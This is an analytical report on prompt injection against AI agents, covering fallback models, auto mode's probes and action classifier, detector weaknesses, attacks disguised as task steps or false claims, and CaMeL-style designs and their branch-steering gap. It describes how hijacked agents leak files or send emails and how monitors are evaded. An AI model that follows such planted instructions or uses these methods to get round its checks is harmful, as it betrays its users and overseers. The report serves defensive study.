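In computer use, Gray Swan optimises the Shade attacker directly against the test cases. If the probes are on during this optimisation, Shade may learn to avoid them, which could explain why they reduce attack success less in computer use than in coding. In that case, the reductions in coding might also shrink if Gray Swan optimised the coding attacker in the same way.

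## Fallback models and checks on actions

Users are exposed to any attack that gets through the whole product, which includes more than the model named on it. In September's coding tests without probes, every successful attack counted against Claude Fable 5.1 had hijacked a different model.

### When an earlier model answers

Like their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable's safeguards include classifiers that screen for dangerous cybersecurity and biology content. When one fires, an earlier model answers instead: Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. This is less disruptive than a refusal, which matters because Anthropic accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless requests.

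These classifiers exist to stop users from misusing the model, and in ordinary use they seldom fire. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it put fallback at under 5% of sessions on average. In September's coding test with the older Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those, and on none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Weighting the two rates by their shares gives the overall rate:

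0.95 × 9.77% + 0.05 × 0% = 9.28%

The reported figure is 9.26%, and rounding in the 95% could explain the difference. Fable 5.1's score in this test therefore almost entirely reflects Opus 4.8's performance.

With the stronger Shade, about 64% of requests went to a fallback model, and none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The overall attack success rate was 56.87%, so attacks must have succeeded on about 89% of the requests that went to a fallback model (56.87 ÷ 0.64).

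This offers little reassurance to someone using Fable 5.1 for coding, because if Opus 4.8 takes over partway through a task and follows a planted instruction, it can use the files and tools the user gave to Fable. The low rate of fallback in everyday sessions is not very reassuring either, since the risk depends on how often fallback happens during an attack.

### Whether the redirected requests were different

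Fable 5.1 answered only the requests that hadn't triggered a classifier, so its results don't establish that it is nearly immune to Shade on its own. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggered the classifiers on the other requests. If it was often the planted instruction, because stealing a password looks like a cyberattack, the requests left for Fable 5.1 may have contained milder or clumsier injections that would have failed against any model.

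The older Shade failed in all 1,800 attempts across nine of the 40 scenarios. All 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered could have come from those nine, in which case Opus 4.8 might have resisted them too. The stronger Shade failed completely in only two scenarios, or 400 attempts. If each attempt counts as one request, at least 2,400 of the 2,826 requests came from scenarios where Shade also succeeded at least once through Opus 4.8. So the choice of scenario can't explain the whole result, although the wording of the injections still could.

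Better evidence comes from the previous generation, because Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without fallback in July. The attack success rate in coding was 0.45%, compared with 9.70% for Fable 5 in September, when Opus 4.8 answered 99% of requests. Selection by the classifier can't explain this gap, because Mythos 5 answered every request itself. Unless Gray Swan changed the older attacker between the two tests, fallback raised the success rate about twentyfold.

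Gray Swan could answer the question for Fable 5.1 by replaying the 2,826 injections against Opus 4.8. If most of them succeeded against Opus 4.8, the resistance would have come from Fable 5.1. Running Mythos 5.1 on all 40 scenarios with the cybersecurity classifier off would be a more direct test, but Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on.

### Fallback in the other tests

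The table compares the September tests of Fable 5.1 without probes. Figures marked "about" are calculated from Anthropic's percentages.

| Test | Share that fell back | Success after fallback | Success when Fable 5.1 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 64% | about 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Computer use, Shade | 10% | 1 of about 280 | 1 of about 2,520 |
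| IPI benchmark | 23% | 1 of 1,653 (0.06%) | 4 of 5,471 (0.07%) |
| Browser use | 16% | 21 of about 176 (12%) | 8 of about 924 (0.9%) |

On the IPI benchmark of replayed attacks, fallback made no measurable difference, and Anthropic concludes that it doesn't degrade robustness there. Five successful attacks are too few to show much. The comparison also favours the fallback model, because about half of the coding runs fell back but fewer than a tenth of the computer-use and tool-use runs did. Opus 4.8 therefore mostly faced coding attacks, which rarely worked on this benchmark, while Fable 5.1 handled most of the computer-use attacks, which worked more often.

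Fable 5's results on the benchmark are a bit more informative because more attacks succeeded and 60% of its runs fell back. The success rate was 1.13% after fallback and 1.43% without it. The attacks are old, and in July they worked on Opus 4.8 in only about 0.5% of single attempts. Handing a request to Opus 4.8 does little harm if the attack would probably fail on either model. Shade's coding attacks are much more effective against Opus 4.8, possibly because Gray Swan trained the attacker on it.

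The browser test resembles the coding tests. Of the 29 successful attacks, 20 were on Opus 4.8, which answered in only 11% of attempts, and one was on Opus 5. The other eight hijacked Fable 5.1 itself, so its clean record in coding is not evidence of general immunity.

Fallback also has side effects outside prompt injection. In an automated test of alignment, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with fallback did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the earlier models used as fallbacks answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic had found something similar with Opus 5 in July, but still judged the combined system safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable of causing harm. That argument is reasonable for a malicious user who wants expert help, but weaker for a planted instruction to send a file to a stranger, which takes little skill.

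Fable 5.2, released in November, still has cybersecurity and biology safeguards. If blocked requests still go to another model, Fable 5.2's injection results will need the same breakdown.

### What auto mode checks

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains how auto mode's probes and action classifier work. When a probe flags a tool result, the system adds a warning to the model's input. Anthropic doesn't say whether the probes worked this way in the Shade tests, but if they did, the model may have ignored a warning in some of the attacks that still succeeded.

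The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and to check that each action matches what the user wants. Before a command that publishes code, for instance, the classifier receives information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same command can be routine or a leak depending on where the code goes. The agent usually responds to a block by trying a safer method or asking the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

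Manual approval is a weak baseline for judging automated checks. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than a real developer, so the study may understate how careful developers are. But developers would have to be far more careful than the testers to match auto mode.

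Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier using some of the successful attacks, and Apollo tested it again with others that Anthropic had never seen. Over both sets, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The posts and cards don't give the classifier's false-alarm rate. The nearest figure comes from Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, where about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action. Some of those blocks were presumably correct.

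### Browser agents with auto mode

Anthropic's most striking results for auto mode come from its own browser test, which had 129 scenarios in July and 110 in September. The table covers models with thinking enabled, with ten attempts per scenario.

| Model and card | Attempts, no safeguards (%) | Scenarios | Attempts, auto mode (%) | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, July | 31.5 | 81 | 0.08 | 1 |
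| Mythos 5, July | 29.7 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 5, July | 3.70 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5, July | 0.93 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Fable 5, September | 6.04 | 18 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Fable 5.1, September | 2.64 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 5, September | 2.09 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5, September | 0.28 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The result for Opus 4.8 is the most informative because auto mode had the most attacks to stop. It cut successful attacks from about 406 in 1,290 attempts to one. With thinking off, the success rate without safeguards was lower, at 17.8%, and again only one attack succeeded with auto mode. The one successful attack on Fable 5 in September also came after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

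For Sonnet 5 in September, by contrast, there were only about three successful attacks to prevent. Even if the 129 scenarios are typical of real use, up to about 2% of scenarios in real use could be vulnerable without any attack succeeding in the test.

Neither card gives results with probes alone, so the contribution of each layer is unknown. The omission is odd because Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, where probes are always on. People who use Cowork without auto mode therefore have probes alone, and no Cowork user has the set-up in the "no safeguards" column.

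In the Shade tests with thinking on, probes cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 by 28% in computer use and 70% in coding. If their effect in the browser was in that range, they left roughly 120 to 290 successful attacks for the action classifier, which stopped all but one. At the 7% miss rate from Apollo's tests, the classifier would have missed 8 to 20. So at least one layer probably worked better in the browser than elsewhere, perhaps because the attacks there were easier to recognise.

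### Whether the two layers fail independently

In Claude Code, an attack that a probe has flagged can still succeed if the model disregards the warning and the classifier allows the action. Anthropic's claim that an attack must defeat both layers therefore isn't quite right for Claude Code. In July, Anthropic made the stronger claim that the two layers "fail independently".

Checking different things at different moments doesn't guarantee that the probes and the classifier fail in statistically independent ways. Suppose the probes fail to stop 30% of otherwise successful attacks and the classifier fails to stop 7%. If the failures are independent, 0.30 × 0.07, or 2.1%, will get past both. If every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the probes, 7% will get past both, and the probes add no protection.

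We should expect some overlap with attacks like Hall and Engelbrecht's, where both the planted text and the set-up command it called for looked like a normal part of the task.

The study of paid testers offers some indirect evidence on whether separate checks fail independently, although one of its two checks was a person. Testers rejected 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked (about 15%), but six of the 116 that it allowed (about 5%). If the failures were independent, we would expect testers to reject about 16 of those 116. The commands that the classifier missed were evidently harder for people to spot too. A person and a classifier presumably have less in common than two automated checks from the same company, so the probes and the classifier seem likely to miss some of the same attacks.

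Anthropic could answer this by publishing how many attacks each layer stopped, how many both would have stopped, and how many neither stopped. The answer would hold only for the attacks tested. Neither card mentions auto mode being on when testers developed the browser attacks. If it was off, the results show how well auto mode stops attacks that nobody had adapted to it.

### The commissioned test and an outside attack

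The August post also reports an independent test of auto mode in coding agents. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios, which covered tools that return text and tasks in a browser. Trajectory Labs supplied its own tools for the browser tasks, so the test did not include the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.

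With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. But with auto mode off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, with 720 attempts each, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The test is good evidence that these models resist this set of attacks, but almost no evidence about auto mode, because so few attacks succeeded without it.

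Codex is a better test of an action check. Auto-review, OpenAI's rough equivalent of auto mode, reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 69%, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the current rate may be lower.

Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against Opus 4.7, which was not among the models tested. If anything, these attacks should have suited the newer Claude models better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gap between the companies is probably real. No attacker had practised on the models or safeguards being tested.

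Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that his attacks on Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, had succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. He ran three variants five times each and called the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. With so few runs, the true rate for a variant that worked three times in five could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even 15% is much higher than Trajectory Labs' result of zero in 720. The difference is most likely because Rehberger designed his attack for auto mode, while Trajectory Labs tested it with attacks built for something else.

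Willison (2026) points out that in a few of Rehberger's runs, auto mode blocked the agent's own attempt to stop the harmful code. An action classifier can therefore block a recovery as well as an attack.

Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. The Next Web reports that, in his paraphrase, the company described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Anthropic's own post says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Rehberger recommends isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its outgoing network connections. Those limits hold even when an injection has fooled the model and both of auto mode's layers, provided that no permitted connection can carry data to the attacker. In the attack on Cowork, a permitted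 connection did so through Anthropic's own servers.

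## Why training and detection leave some attacks working

### No enforced boundary between instructions and data

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He was writing for security professionals who expect a fix like the one for SQL injection, which works because a database can enforce the separation between commands and data. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and neither markers nor training can make it enforce that separation. He concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

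He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a security term for a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore recommends limiting the system's actions with ordinary code and reducing the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the access its user would give that stranger.

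Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in its post on Atlas that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the software security organisation OWASP, still called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

The lack of a boundary between trusted and untrusted tokens explains why attacks can succeed, but not how often they do. All the models on Gray Swan's benchmark have this weakness, yet attacks succeed far less often against Claude models than against most others, so training evidently makes a large difference. The argument also applies only to current designs. A commenter on Schneier on Security objected that a different architecture might keep the two kinds of token apart.

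### Learning from known attacks

Training and probes both rely on examples, so they may fail when an attacker finds an attack unlike those examples. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on 12 defences fit this explanation, as does the stronger Shade's success against Opus 5.

How many attacks a detector catches can depend as much on the setting as on the attack. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 public detectors at the threshold where each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo's tool results. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The best detector on AgentDojo, from Horizon-Labs, was trained on inputs that resembled an agent's. It caught 82.2% of the injections there but 37.7% on BIPIA.

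Training on an attack hardly helped PIGuard detect it inside a tool result. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu inserted into a third benchmark, but as short standalone prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool results, PIGuard detected 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Liu used fixed attacks, so an attacker who adapted to a particular detector should succeed more often.

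Training the model itself on more attacks doesn't necessarily help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities used two automated tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B. They then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. The copy trained on 7,132 attacks was easier to hijack with new attacks than the copy trained on 4,282. The most effective new attack succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the first copy and 11 of 40 against the second.

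A gap of eight tasks could be due to chance, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think both tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the extra attacks added little variety. *AutoPI* (2026) therefore recommends that testers look for many distinct techniques as well as a high success rate.

The researchers then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques. Agents trained on the attacks it found resisted much better. Attackers who revised their injections for about 250 tries succeeded in at most 10% of the same 40 tasks. The researchers had also trained these agents to check each action against the user's request, so the variety of attacks may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that training on known attacks can work quite well if the examples are varied enough. Nobody knows how much variety is enough,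 because attackers can keep inventing techniques.

### Attacks that look like part of the task

Some attacks contain little for a detector to flag. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injection techniques, includes attacks that present the harmful step as a natural part of the user's task, and attacks that use statements of fact instead of commands. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a user asked Claude's computer-use agent to follow the set-up instructions in a PDF. The malicious command was one of the steps and, as with Hall and Engelbrecht's repository, it therefore didn't conflict with the user's request.

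In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted similar steps in 500 README files from real projects. An agent running the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaked private files in up to 85% of runs. The researchers tried 12 rule-based scanners and six language models as detectors, and none worked reliably without flagging too many harmless files. Fifteen people who reviewed the files also missed the planted steps, though the researchers had asked them to check for clarity, not security.

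An attacker can also make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) generated 4,200 pairs of emails for an assistant that could send replies. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which claimed in one email that the assistant already had authority to act and made an ordinary request in the other. Two public detectors from Meta had ROC AUCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two kinds of email apart, where 0.5 is chance.

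That result isn't surprising, since such a claim can be true and the detectors were given only the email, not what the user had authorised. A probe that reads the model's activations could in principle also use the user's request, but it couldn't check facts that aren't in the model's input.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attack an assistant running the same model by writing and revising emails to it. The user had authorised the assistant only to read. The attacker got the assistant to send an email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. It most often did this by forging an earlier message from the user. The attacker's first email worked 61.4% of the time, so repeated tries can't explain most of the increase. However, the attacker knew the developer's instructions to the assistant, and the assistant might have been more careful about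 a more serious action than sending a reply, such as making a payment.

*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tests an attack that makes no request of the agent. A user asks a coding agent to add a software package, and the public description of the attacker's package falsely says a rival is no longer being developed. The agent chose the attacker's package in all 72 test cases. Across 13 other agents, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, with rates from zero to almost 100%.

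After reading the papers on 12 published defences, Louck and colleagues concluded that none could separate this claim from ordinary marketing. The text comes from a legitimate source, it is supposed to influence the choice, and the user asked for a package. They propose checking whether a publisher is making claims about someone else's product. The check stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and affected none of 348 honest choices, but it doesn't catch false claims that publishers make about their own products.

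Some of these attacks fall outside the usual definition of indirect prompt injection because they plant no instruction, but that makes the user no safer. The same is true of Rehberger's attack on auto mode, where, as Willison later agreed with a reader, the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website.

### The cost of a stricter rule

Agents need some of the instructions they find in outside text, so banning them from following any would make them less useful. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents pick out the useful ones, using 89 command-line tasks. They moved a necessary detail from each user's request to somewhere the agent would naturally look, such as a code comment, and placed an irrelevant instruction next to it. A good agent would use the detail and ignore the instruction.

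Their score multiplies the two abilities:

task alignment = cue utilisation × distraction resistance

Cue utilisation is how often the agent completes the task after seeing the missing detail, counting only tasks it can solve from the full request. Distraction resistance is how often it ignores the irrelevant instruction after seeing it. GPT-5.5 scored 85% on cue utilisation and 27% on distraction resistance, for a task alignment of 23%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 77% and 94%, for a task alignment of 72%. The irrelevant instructions were harmless, so GPT-5.5's low resistance doesn't mean it would follow malicious ones as often.

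Mavali and colleagues also tried six defences against prompt injection. The defences made agents follow fewer irrelevant instructions, but mostly by making them ignore details they needed as well. Opus 4.7's score shows that a model can do fairly well at both ignoring irrelevant instructions and using the details it needs, so the trade-off isn't fixed.

Detectors can also block legitimate tasks. Liu found that PIGuard, at its default threshold, would have stopped 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks when no attack was present. One of the tool results it flagged was a message confirming a password change.

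Training can have similar side effects. In an example from *RAISED* (2026), a user authorises an agent to change a password and tells it to finish without help. The original model finds the verification code with its tools and completes the change. A version trained to resist injection stops and asks the user for the code. Training had discouraged the model from following directions in tool results but given it little practice at recognising useful ones.

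Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some of this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose an email claims that a manager has approved a refund. The agent can't check the claim, and a fraudulent email would look identical to a genuine one. If the agent pays with probability p, it will pay a fraudulent request with probability p and refuse a genuine one with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount. Better judgement can't change this, so the agent needs other evidence, such as a digital signature, a company record or an answer from the user.

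The proof doesn't show how often an agent will face two cases it can't tell apart. This might happen rarely to an agent with access to the company's approval records but every day to one that has only the email.

### The case that the problem is nearly solved

Attack success rates on several tests have fallen to almost zero, and some people think a solution is close. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on the July result, in which no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios, but noted that this held only with auto mode on. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully".

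For The Decoder's headline to be right, attackers who practised on Opus 5 with auto mode would have to do no better than the attacks in the test. The test scenarios would have to represent what agents encounter in real use, including attacks that look like part of the task. Auto mode would also have to let through enough legitimate work that people keep it on.

The first condition is the most doubtful. Rehberger designed his attack for auto mode and reported that it usually worked, although he attacked a coding agent and not a browser. Willison said in June that 6,000 failed attempts in one case gave no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model's perfect record on other benchmarks depended on which attacks the testers used.

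Even if all three conditions held and the 1,290 attempts were independent, the test couldn't rule out a true rate of about 0.23%, or 2,300 hijackings per million such injections. Anthropic said that its browser agent's rate of about 1% with Opus 4.5 "still represents meaningful risk".

The optimists have a stronger case if "solved" means that casual attacks rarely work. That would be a real improvement for most users, but not enough for an organisation that expects targeted attacks.

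### CaMeL

Some designs limit what an injection can do even when it fools a model. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL combines Willison's 2023 idea of using two separate language models with capabilities, an older security technique that attaches permissions to data. It works as follows:

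1. A planning model reads the user's request but no outside content. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from an outside text, such as a date in an email, it passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model can't call tools or change the program.
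4. The interpreter labels the answer as coming from an untrusted source, and tracks the label as the program uses the answer.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. A policy might forbid sending a private file to an address that came from an untrusted email.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's email, and one message contains a planted request to forward internal documents. The program lists the messages, summarises them and shows the result. It has no step that sends anything, so the request can't cause documents to be forwarded, however persuasive it is, but it could still corrupt the summary.

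Researchers call this guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted text can't add actions to the plan or change its order or conditions. It doesn't depend on recognising the attack. The policies give some further protection when an attacker supplies a false value for a step already in the plan, such as a different recipient for an email.

CaMeL's protection for data has gaps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the interpreter can miss indirect influence. If a program changes a value only when an email contains "yes", an unchanged value reveals that the email didn't contain it, but the interpreter may still label the value as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that when the planner retries after an error, the new attempt starts with no untrusted labels, even though it depends on error messages from the previous one. CaMeL censors those messages, but this gives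 no formal guarantee.

The false claim about a rival package also gets past CaMeL. The user hasn't named a package, so the name must come from the public catalogue. As Louck and colleagues observe, a policy must either block the task or allow names from the catalogue, including the attacker's.

CaMeL's policies can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that CaMeL completed 37.5% of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with its policies on, about half its rate with them off. The paper's own system completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The test was small and run by the developers of a rival system, but it suggests that better tracking of data could recover much of the loss.

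### Why screens are harder

CaMeL suits tasks where the planner can predict which tools it will need. A computer-use agent normally looks at the screen after every action to choose the next one. A planner without access to the screen can't determine whether the browser is already open, where a button is or whether a pop-up will cover it.

It is also harder to write policies for screen actions. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click might log in, delete a file or open a hostile website, depending on what is on the screen at that point.

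*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL by having the planner write branches for many possible screens in advance. A quarantined vision model describes the current screen, and another quarantined check compares the description with the plan's expected screens. The interpreter then chooses one of the prepared branches. The resulting plans are much longer, averaging 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

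The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 109 of the automatically scored tasks on its own. With Claude reading the screen inside the protected design, the agent completed 31 of those tasks (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) at least once in five attempts. The paper's summary gives the 57% rate, but 28% is closer to what a user would experience, because with repeated attempts someone has to recognise which one succeeded and undo any damage from the others.

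The protected agent still has a weakness that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker can't add a new action but can trick the vision model into choosing the wrong branch or the wrong place to click. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website.

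Foerster and colleagues tried checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code, and asking a second model to confirm each choice. Attacks got past both checks, and when the researchers broadened the second check to catch more attacks, it blocked more legitimate actions. The design therefore still depends on detection to stop branch steering, although the attacker can only misuse actions already in the plan. The researchers left out CaMeL's data policies, which might stop some of these attacks if someone found a way to apply them to clicks.

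Coding agents' work is also hard to plan in advance. In nearly all of Mavali and colleagues' tasks, the agent needs a detail that it can find only after starting. CaMeL's planner could use the quarantined model to get a missing file name or version number. But if a set-up guide or error message determines which commands to run, the planner can't write them in advance.
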